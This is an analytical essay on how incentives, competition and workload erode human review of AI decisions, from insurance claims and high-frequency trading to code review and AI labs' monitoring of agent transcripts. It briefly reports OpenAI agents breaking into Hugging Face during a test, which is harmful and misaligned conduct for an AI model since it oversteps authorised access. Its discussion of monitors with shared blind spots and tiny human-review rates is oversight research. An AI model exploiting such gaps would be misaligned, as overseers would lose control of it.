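Suppose the handler loses $500 of her bonus if the insurer traces a mistake to her. A careful check catches an error in 1.2 per cent of claims, so it saves her $6 on average. It also takes half an hour that she needs for her daily target, and she would pay $20 to avoid the check. She therefore signs without reading, although a careful check would be worth $70 to the insurer. Her manager will have trouble noticing, because a careful handler lets 8 bad drafts through in 1,000 claims and a careless one 20, and the office hears about them only if someone complains.

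A worker can also delegate too little. If the insurer punished every mistake and ignored delays, the handler would protect herself by checking drafts that hardly need it.

Even a conscientious worker may not know which drafts to check, because AI systems often handle one case well and a similar one badly. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that users who cannot see this pattern delegate some tasks the system does badly and keep others it does well. He compares the system's knowledge to a bridge with safe spans of two metres and dangerous ones of eight. The spans average five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of her walk on the long ones, so the average weighted by her time on each is 6.8 metres.

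In the mathematical version, the system has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, with larger errors in wider gaps. Users' questions fall more often into wide gaps because those cover more of the range. If the points are scattered randomly, as Gans assumes, the average error users encounter is twice the average found by weighting every gap equally. An insurer that chose its software using a benchmark with equal weighting would set *q* too low and delegate too much.

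More training does not remove the problem in this model. If the system is trained on twice as many points, the spans shrink to one metre and four metres, but the user still spends 80 per cent of her walk on the long ones. Knowing where the long spans are helps her more, because she can then use the system only on the short ones. Gans adds that users who fear rare but serious failures may avoid a useful system altogether, so not knowing how reliable a system is can also lead people to delegate too little.

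An employer can delegate too much when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose a wrong decision still costs $10,000 in total, but the insurer bears only $3,000 and the customer bears the rest. The check then costs the insurer $50 and saves it only $36, so the insurer drops the check, even though the check prevents $120 of losses overall. With these numbers, the insurer stops checking once it bears less than about 42 per cent of the loss.

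An insurer loses money when its software pays an invalid claim, but it keeps the money when the software refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up. An insurer that looked only at its own costs would therefore continue to check the payments but send the refusals without anyone reading them.

### When waiting is worth it

Many decisions are not urgent, so the first premise does not always apply. A customer who receives a letter the next morning cannot tell whether the draft waited ten minutes or five hours. If the delay costs nothing, the half-hour check costs only $40 and still prevents a loss of $120.

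Large decisions can also justify a long wait. If a system is wrong once in 200 decisions and each error would cost $10 million, a reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the errors saves an average of $10,000 per decision. That is enough to pay for 35 hours of review, even when delay costs $200 an hour. Current practice at AI companies fits this pattern. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main body of software, while people at the leading companies still make decisions such as whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to start delegating some of these decisions soon.

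Waiting can itself be valuable. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth if left alone. Because building is hard to undo, waiting can be more profitable if useful information may arrive in the meantime. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open "option value."

For example, an insurer has to decide whether to demolish or repair a flooded house. There is a 70 per cent chance that the structure is unsound. Demolishing a sound house would waste $100,000, and repairing an unsound one would waste $60,000. If the insurer decides today, it should demolish, with an expected loss of $30,000. If it waits two weeks for an engineer's survey, it pays $5,000 for the survey and the family's hotel and then makes the right decision, so waiting saves an expected $25,000.

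This is a reason to wait, but not necessarily to wait for a human. The insurer's software could order the survey and pause until the results came in. Human review has often provided a pause by accident, because a file sat on someone's desk while more letters and reports arrived. An organisation that automates the decision loses this benefit unless it builds a pause into the new process.

### Scarce humans and their bargaining power

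A more optimistic view is that the remaining human steps will become more valuable as machines take over the rest. The economist Charles Jones and others describe production as a chain of interdependent tasks whose weakest link limits the output. If only the hour of review prevents an organisation from doubling its output, the people who can do the review are in a strong position. If delay costs $20 an hour, the insurer in the example would pay its handlers up to $220 an hour before it preferred to drop the check.

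There is some evidence that human judgement makes AI systems more productive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic estimates that in one set of data Claude's success rate falls to 50 per cent on tasks that take about 3.5 hours of work. In its chat service, where users can correct Claude along the way, the rate stays above 50 per cent until tasks reach about 19 hours. Users may bring different tasks to the chat service, so their corrections may not explain the whole difference. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, argues in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that human oversight is worth more on complex tasks because Claude struggles most with those.

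Anthropic's own hiring supports the optimistic view only for some workers. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers emphasised judgement and autonomy more than before. But TechRadar reports that junior employees fell from 27 per cent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent by mid-2026. Experienced people may gain bargaining power while beginners find it harder to get a job.

The main difficulty for the optimistic view is that the more the handlers earn as a bottleneck, the more the insurer can save by replacing them. It can do so and still have each draft checked. Suppose a second AI system can review a draft for $1 with no noticeable delay, but catches only 40 per cent of the errors. This prevents an average loss of $80 a claim, so the insurer gains $79, compared with $70 from the handler who catches 60 per cent. The insurer therefore replaces her, even though she catches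 more errors.

Anthropic's employees have already begun to use AI in this way. Hochstein lists examples from the company's report, including an agent that reviews another's output and one that sorts other agents' requests for attention.

How far this can go depends on what the human contributes. Anthropic says some of its work, such as sales calls and interviews, has to remain human, and a faster machine can't replace a person if the customer wants to talk to one. Claims handlers have less protection, because the customer never sees who checked the claim. But the insurer's two systems may make the same mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A second system that catches 40 per cent of errors in a test could then miss nearly all the ones that matter, and no handlers would be left to find them.

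## How competition affects the choice to keep humans in charge

In the last example, the insurer saved $9 a claim by having a second AI system check the drafts instead of a handler. An insurer with no competitors could decide that human judgement is worth $9 a claim and keep its handlers. The second premise of the argument is that keeping them costs an insurer more once its rivals switch to AI, because the rivals can use the same saving to cut their premiums. This claim is popular. For example, an opinion column in NDTV Profit argues that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, but offers no evidence.

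### A game between two firms

Suppose two insurers each decide whether to keep human review. The table shows their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with the first insurer's profit first.

| | Second insurer keeps review | Second insurer drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First insurer keeps review | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First insurer drops review | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If the second insurer keeps review, the first earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the second drops review, the first earns 7 by dropping it too and only 4 by keeping it. Dropping review pays more either way, and the second insurer is in the same position, so both drop it even if their managers understand the whole table. Each then earns 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

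Suppose instead that the insurers each earn $12 million a year when both drop review, perhaps because they keep most of the savings instead of cutting premiums. Each still does best by dropping review whatever the other does, but both now earn more than if they had both kept it, so they no longer face a dilemma. Other people may still lose. If customers with wrongly refused claims lose $6 million a year, the insurers and customers together get $18 million, compared with $20 million when both insurers keep review.

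The original dilemma may be good for customers. The two insurers lose $6 million between them when both drop review. If that money goes to customers as lower premiums, and the extra mistakes cost customers less than $6 million, customers come out ahead. Ordinary price competition works like this, since sellers would all prefer high prices but undercut each other. So we can't conclude that the public is worse off just because firms face a dilemma.

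Firms drop review in both games, so seeing them drop it doesn't tell us which game they are playing. Managers' complaints that competition left them no choice don't tell us either, because managers can easily say this in both games. A better test is whether a firm supports a binding rule that every insurer must keep review. Such a rule would raise its profit from 7 to 10 in the first game and lower it from 12 to 10 in the second. Large firms sometimes support rules because they burden smaller rivals more, so support is stronger evidence that they are in the first game if the rule costs every firm about the same and comes with inspections. Researchers could also compare profits in two similar countries, only one of which requires human review.

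Insurers also face this choice every year, which can discourage them from dropping review. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. An insurer that drops review first gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. It does better to keep review if it values next year's profit at more than four-sevenths, or about 57 per cent, of this year's. But this works only if each insurer can tell when the other has dropped review, which may be hard if a rival keeps its reviewers but stops giving them time to read.

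### When overruling the software weakens a firm

Competition can also reward a firm for making its software hard to overrule. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that a negotiator can gain by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from her own. The best delegate is often someone less desperate to reach a deal. A firm has much more freedom to choose an AI agent's preferences than a human delegate's.

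Suppose an insurer and a builder are arguing over a repair bill, and any settlement between $6,000 and $10,000 would suit both. The insurer uses software that never pays more than $7,000, and the builder knows that nobody at the insurer can raise the limit. He accepts $7,000 because otherwise he would get nothing. If a manager could overrule the software, the builder would hold out for more and ask for her. Keeping a human in charge can therefore cost the insurer money even if her time is free.

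If the builder then buys software that never accepts less than $9,000, the two systems cannot reach a deal and both sides lose. Hadfield and Koh warn that choosing AI agents' preferences could become this kind of race to the bottom, though they have no evidence that it is happening.

### Selection

An industry can hand over its decisions to automated systems even if no manager considers what her rivals are doing. Suppose insurers that keep human review have 90 per cent of the market and automated insurers have 10 per cent. The insurers with human review shrink by 5 per cent a year because their premiums are higher, while the automated ones grow by 15 per cent. Even if no manager changes her policy, the automated insurers will have 43 per cent of the market after ten years and 84 per cent after twenty.

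Persuading managers that human review matters would do little good, because the insurers that kept it would still shrink. But competition favours automated firms only if their savings come before the losses from their mistakes. If careless insurers bore those losses within a year, they might shrink instead.

People have long disagreed about technological determinism, which is roughly the view that technology reshapes society along a course that people do little to choose. Opponents point to cases in which particular people chose one design over another. Both sides can be right at different scales, because an insurer's board may choose freely while economic and military competition determines which kinds of organisation still exist in fifty years.

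Competition also affects states. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by others. In their account, states compete more strongly under some structures of the international system than others, and stronger competition makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. Unlike selection, this mechanism depends on leaders thinking about their rivals. Selection is probably weaker among states than among firms, because a state that falls behind usually becomes poorer and weaker without disappearing.

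Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme model of selection, developed by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from ordinary machines. The mutants take over, until machines produce only more machines and human consumption falls to zero. The market fails because buyers cannot tell what they are buying, so the result has little bearing on markets where they can.

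### The speed race in financial markets

Economists have measured the effects of competition on human decisions most precisely in high-frequency trading. People handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, but computers now handle nearly all of them. Some trading firms make money by posting prices at which they will buy and sell a share. When the price of a related asset changes, these posted prices are briefly out of date, and other firms rush to trade at them before the firm that posted them can cancel. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so the firm whose order arrives first takes the whole profit, even if every firm saw the price change at the same instant.

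Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that this way of processing orders causes a wasteful race for speed. Firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space near the exchanges, and much of this spending only offsets their rivals' spending. Investors pay as well, because firms that post prices widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses they expect.

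Ordinary market data show which trader won a race but not who lost, because an order that arrives too late doesn't change the list of open orders. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) instead used every message, including failed attempts, that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Among the 100 largest companies, they found an average of about 537 races a day in each company's shares, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something she sees, at least 25,000 times as long. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

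The average race was worth only about £2. But races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, and the data are more than ten years old.

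No firm could win these races with a human approving each order, so the second premise holds for single orders. People at the firms still choose the strategies, set risk limits and can switch the programs off. Both versions of the two-firm game also seem to have occurred in the history of electronic trading. It made trading cheaper for investors, with most of the improvement coming by the mid-2000s. Firms have since cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths, and it is much harder to see how investors benefit from that.

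### Why exchanges have kept the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a remedy called frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together, so firms compete on price instead of arrival time. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and one firm is five millionths of a second faster than another. Its speed helps only if news arrives in the last five millionths of a second of the interval, about one time in 20,000. Otherwise both firms' orders go into the same batch.

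Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, asked why large exchanges have not embraced this remedy. American exchanges earn only about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade. They earn much more by selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that this revenue was $675 million to $790 million in 2015, and project that it grew to at least $1.3 billion by 2022.

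In their model, if only one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would attract traders and could charge them more. Other exchanges would then copy it, competition would push fees back down, and none of them could still sell speed. The exchanges are therefore all better off if none of them switches, and they can keep this up because they compete repeatedly, like the two insurers. They are also in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms cooperate by keeping the speed race going, at investors' expense.

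A single exchange could slow the race, which no single trading firm can do, but it lacks a lasting reward for doing so. Budish and colleagues suggest that regulators could provide one by giving the first exchange to switch a modest period of exclusivity, and might not need to force every exchange to change. Something similar could work in insurance, where insurers have to race if a broker sends customers to whichever one answers first. If the broker instead collects answers for a day and compares them on price and quality, an insurer can have a human check its answer without losing the customer to a faster rival.

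### The flash crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the drop with the futures regulator. The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* cover almost 8,000 shares and funds that traded that day.

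A large investor had set a program to sell futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index at a rate equal to 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

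An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise. The investor's program kept selling for about six more minutes, so the recovery did not depend on anyone stopping the program.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to enter, change and cancel orders. The company has an interest in this explanation, and low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also covered only one market. A second crisis began at about the same time in individual shares, and the circuit breakers meant to halt the whole stock market did not trigger that day, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes. Later that month, the SEC said it was working with exchanges on pauses for any individual share whose price moved too far.

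Many firms also have their own rules for when to stop trading. A firm that stops alone loses business to firms that continue, and if many stop at once, investors who need to sell may find no buyers. When the exchange stops everyone together, no firm can get ahead by continuing. The five-second pause was half a million times longer than the margin in a typical race between traders, but they lost little money from it because most losses from delay in this market come from rivals acting first.

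### AI developers in 2026

AI companies may have more to lose by waiting than traders do. Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when an early lead could become permanent. They report that AI companies expect an early advantage to compound into "a durable lead" once models help to build their successors. Companies may act on this expectation even if it is wrong. A lasting lead would undermine the restraint that comes from repeated competition. The two insurers kept review because each could punish the other in later years, but if one year's lead decides the contest, a company has little reason to fear later punishment.

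Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that expects the payoff of 4 from holding back alone would make this change.

Several people then called for developers to slow down together, including in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

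We would expect these calls from companies that would all prefer a slower race. But a leading company may also like a slowdown because it protects its lead, and publishing an essay is easy. Opening its records to outsiders would be stronger evidence. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies' disclosures about what they have handed over to AI agents are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. In the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A company that wanted to slow down only if its rivals did could not yet verify that they had.

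OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless each paused some of their work unilaterally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI later stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

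The claim that nobody can slow down alone is therefore too strong, since a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and stay in business. It might not survive a pause of a year, though. Both companies had just had security incidents, so pausing may have been in their own interest whatever their rivals did. Pausing also costs less than keeping humans in charge, because human review is an ongoing expense.

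### Customers, courts and spare profits

One objection to the second premise is that careless firms get sued. In the two-firm game, an insurer gains $4 million a year by dropping review if its rival keeps it, and $3 million if its rival has dropped it. If every insurer without review had to pay more than $4 million a year in damages, both would keep it. But courts don't hear about every mistake, and if an insurer without review has a one in four chance of paying in a given year, the damages must exceed $16 million to have the same effect.

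Careless firms can also lose customers to careful rivals, which lowers the careless firm's profit and raises the rival's. If $5 million of profit moves from an insurer that drops review to one that keeps it, each earns $9 million, and an insurer does better to keep review whether or not its rival does. This requires customers who can recognise careful review. Traders in the American stock market can compare every exchange almost instantly, which is why Budish and colleagues expect a better exchange to win business. Insurance customers, however, seldom know how an insurer handles claims until they make one.

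Market power gives some firms enough profit to keep human review even if rivals drop it. An insurer whose customers rarely switch can keep paying claims handlers for years, but it may not, because its owners can keep the money instead. The trading race shows that having few competitors does not by itself slow the pace. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms won 82 per cent of the races, yet races still occurred about once a minute in each large company's shares. Stock exchanges have some market power when they sell faster access, and they have used it to profit from the race.

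A third objection is that firms adopt technology slowly and slow firms often survive. Budish and colleagues found that American exchanges' market shares were fairly stable over time, so selection there has been weak. Milner and Solstad attribute much of the difference in countries' economic development to how intensively they use technology, which means many countries have lagged behind and survived. In the invented insurance market, too, careful insurers still had more than half of the business after ten years. Slow selection gives customers, courts or regulators time to change the payoffs. AI developers may have less time. According to Anthropic figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising.

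## Human review that no longer decides the outcome

An insurer whose rivals have automated can keep its claims handlers and give each one more draft letters to sign. This saves much of the money and still lets the company tell customers that a person checks every claim. The third premise is that such review stops deciding outcomes, so the letters would be almost the same if the handlers signed them unread.

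### How review becomes a formality

Software drafts letters faster than anyone can read them, so each handler's workload depends mainly on how many claims come in and how many handlers the insurer employs. A handler with seven and a half minutes for each claim can't study the photographs and ring the plumber, so she checks what is quick to check, such as whether the letter names the right customer and the sum looks plausible.

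Most of the drafts are right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice. If the software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, she sees about one bad draft a day. If it improves to 0.5 per cent, she sees about one every four working days. People often miss things that rarely occur. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

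After a few hundred good drafts in a row, the handler has learned that reading them closely rarely changes anything. She starts approving them by default and pauses only if something catches her eye. Her managers see that she rejects very few drafts, conclude that the work is easy, and raise her target.

Customers may still be better off. Suppose the software's error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent while the share of errors that handlers catch falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Wrong letters then fall from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent of those sent, even though human review has weakened. The insurer will notice the weaker review only if the software gets worse, perhaps because a storm brings unfamiliar kinds of claims. If the error rate returned to 2 per cent and handlers still caught only 20 per cent of errors, 1.6 per cent of letters would be wrong, twice as many as before the software improved. *Risks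 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets through.

### When a firm won't pay for the check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which machines' output grows faster than people's capacity to check it, and compares two costs for every task.

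Automating a task costs *i* / *K*, where *i* is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and *K* combines computing power with reusable knowledge. This cost falls towards zero as *K* grows. Firms automate a task once the cost is lower than the human wage, *w*.

Verifying the result costs *w* × *t* / *S*, where *t* is the time before anyone can tell whether the outcome was right. That time is a fraction of a second for a program that won't run and years for an investment. *S* is the checker's experience, which lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. More computing power does not by itself reduce this cost. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than their verification budget, *B*, the most they are willing to spend on it.

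The two comparisons sort tasks into four zones.

| | People can afford to verify it | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. In a hypothetical economy of 100 tasks, machines can cheaply do 40 and people can afford to verify 60, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The gap is minus 20 points, yet firms can profitably automate 10 tasks that nobody will check. These 10 tasks are the Runaway Risk Zone, and Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the danger depends on the size of this zone, not on the gap. If *K* doubles, machines can cheaply do 80 tasks. If people can afford to verify 45 of those, the zone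 grows to 35 tasks.

*B* reflects only the firm's own losses, so a firm may use machines whose work it can't afford to check. The insurer dropped its $50 check because customers bore most of the loss, and that puts the task in the Runaway Risk Zone. If the insurer bore the whole loss, the same task, with the same software and handler, would be in the safe zone. So "too expensive to verify" can simply mean that someone else pays for the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm another reason to check too little.

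The harm can grow faster than the number of automated tasks. Suppose 10 per cent of unchecked results are not what people wanted. If machines do 1,000 tasks and people check 600 of them, 40 bad results get through. If machines do 10,000 tasks and people still check only 600, the number of bad results rises to 940, more than twenty times as many for ten times the tasks.

Some of the model's results follow almost directly from its definitions. For example, cheaper computing expands what firms automate, and a larger *B* expands what they check. The prediction that the Runaway Risk Zone will keep growing is less certain. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assume that people gain less experience as machines take over routine work. They only sketch how budgets and wages might respond. If better tools shortened *t* quickly enough,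 or courts made firms pay for more of their mistakes, the zone could shrink. The kind of work machines take on also matters, because a mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find.

The model also includes a large penalty for the risk that a second AI system shares the blind spots of the one it checks. Catalini and colleagues assumed the size of this penalty rather than measuring it.

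### When a worker won't do the check

In that model, firms decide whether to pay for checks. But as the handler's bonus showed, a worker may skip a check that her employer wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the worker's decision instead. She chooses how much work to delegate and how carefully to check it, weighing only her own rewards and effort.

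The following example uses payoffs from the paper's own illustration. The worker gets a task right 75 per cent of the time. A success is worth 8 to her, a failure costs her 6, and doing the task herself costs her 2.5 in effort. On average she gets

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.

She is also poor at finding an AI system's mistakes, so checking is never worth her effort. If the system is right 57 per cent of the time, delegating gives her 1.98, so she does the work herself. At 58 per cent, delegating gives her 2.12, so she hands over everything. This slight improvement in the AI system lowers the share of tasks done correctly from 75 to 58 per cent. In the paper's illustration, the employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, and its average gain falls from 6.75 to 3.08.

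The worker in this model isn't lazy or biased, and she knows exactly how reliable the system is. A worker who was better at catching errors would delegate the work and check it, and her employer could gain from the AI system. Huang and colleagues find that the sudden switch becomes gradual if delegating more of the work gets increasingly burdensome for the worker, but that workers who check poorly still delegate too much.

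The two models imply different remedies. Making the insurer pay for wrongly refused claims raises *B*, but a handler whose bonus and daily target stay the same has no new reason to read the photographs. Huang and colleagues find that employers can reduce the problem by rewarding checking itself, if they can observe it.

Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to records of one clinician reading 38 sets of chest X-rays. Alone, the clinician was right about all 14 possible conditions in 45 per cent of cases, and the AI system was right in 37 per cent. With the system's help, the clinician was right in 39 per cent and took a third less time. This resembles the worker who gives up accuracy to save effort, but the difference in the clinician's accuracy is only two cases. They present the exercise as an illustration of the model, not a test of it.

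### Experiments with unreliable advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted.

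Experienced people make similar mistakes under time pressure. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 airline pilots fly through icing conditions in a simulator, with little time to work out which part of the aircraft was affected. Accurate advice helped the pilots, but they did worse with inaccurate advice than with none, especially when the display gave instructions instead of describing the ice. A claims handler who receives a finished letter is more like the pilots who got instructions.

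A better aid can also make people less careful. For his 2022 paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI system. Recruiters given a more accurate system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than recruiters given a weaker one.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool such as a calculator but keeps control of the reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people could ask an AI assistant for help while answering puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly.

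In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with an assistant than without one when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had misled them. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payments and feedback for each answer. These changes affected how well people did overall, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

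Whether following the assistant is a mistake depends on how often it is right. With a gain of 25 points when it is right and a loss of 15 when it is wrong, people do better on average if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, they gain about 21 points on average. Someone who follows such an assistant on a low-stakes puzzle may be behaving sensibly. But she can't also catch its errors, which is the reviewer's job.

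People sometimes catch a machine's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault had caused the county's risk tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. A handler who sees only the software's summary of a claim has much less to compare it with.

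### Approval fatigue

AI agents make review harder because they ask for approval while they work. A programmer using an agent to fix a bug may have to approve every command and file change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper argues that users have conflicting roles because they want the agent to finish but must also be ready to stop it.

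*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have named approval fatigue as a central weakness of confirmation requests. Anthropic has reported that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of these requests. That figure alone does not show fatigue, because most requests may be harmless.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This seems sensible, since users who stop approving every small step can focus on steps that seem wrong. However, the finding does not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

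Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that following an agent's actions through a long plan as it runs is much harder than judging the pages a search engine returns. They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of good work, training may favour plans that are easy to skim, which would give reviewers even less reason to read closely. The paper is a review and an argument with no experiment, so the loop remains a hypothesis.

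Two changes might improve human review. A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the machine's, so that its answer does not influence hers. An agent could also finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, so that it interrupts her less often. But deciding first takes most of the time that delegation was supposed to save, and reviewing a finished batch comes too late if one of the changes was harmful and permanent.

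### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them.

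Output per developer reached the target after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
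| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits the explanation that review volume rose and reviewers approved by default.

The company as a whole did more careful reviewing than before, which the percentages don't show. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written comment and 11 received no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period, and about 65 of them received a comment while 99 received no human review. The number with a comment therefore grew by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

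He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, or automated reviewers may now catch them. Some damage may also not have appeared yet, because these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The study therefore shows that human review declined, but not whether the remaining reviewers would have caught a bad change.

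Some companies have stopped treating human review as a goal. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The paper describes a dispute between people who see human review as the obstacle to faster software development and people who think humans must stay involved at every step. A company that requires human approval but leaves no time for it has also given up human review, but unlike StrongDM, it doesn't admit this.

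### Fifty reviews a week

AI companies have gone further in some parts of their own work. Pistillo and colleagues divide AI research and development into doing the work, making decisions, and reviewing. Agents have largely taken over doing the work, while people still make most of the decisions. Automated monitors now review most of what the agents do and pass a small part to people.

At Anthropic, these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, each a record of an agent's activity. Anthropic reports that they flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million (0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent). Pistillo and colleagues say in their summary that the share is less than 0.01 per cent, which is correct, but that limit is at least a hundred times higher than the share they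 calculated. They infer that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of transcripts from OpenAI's coding agents went on to further review.

The Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform and only dedicated checks for harmful or unwanted behaviour. It does not count engineers reading what their own agents have written, so people may see more than one in a million of the agents' results.

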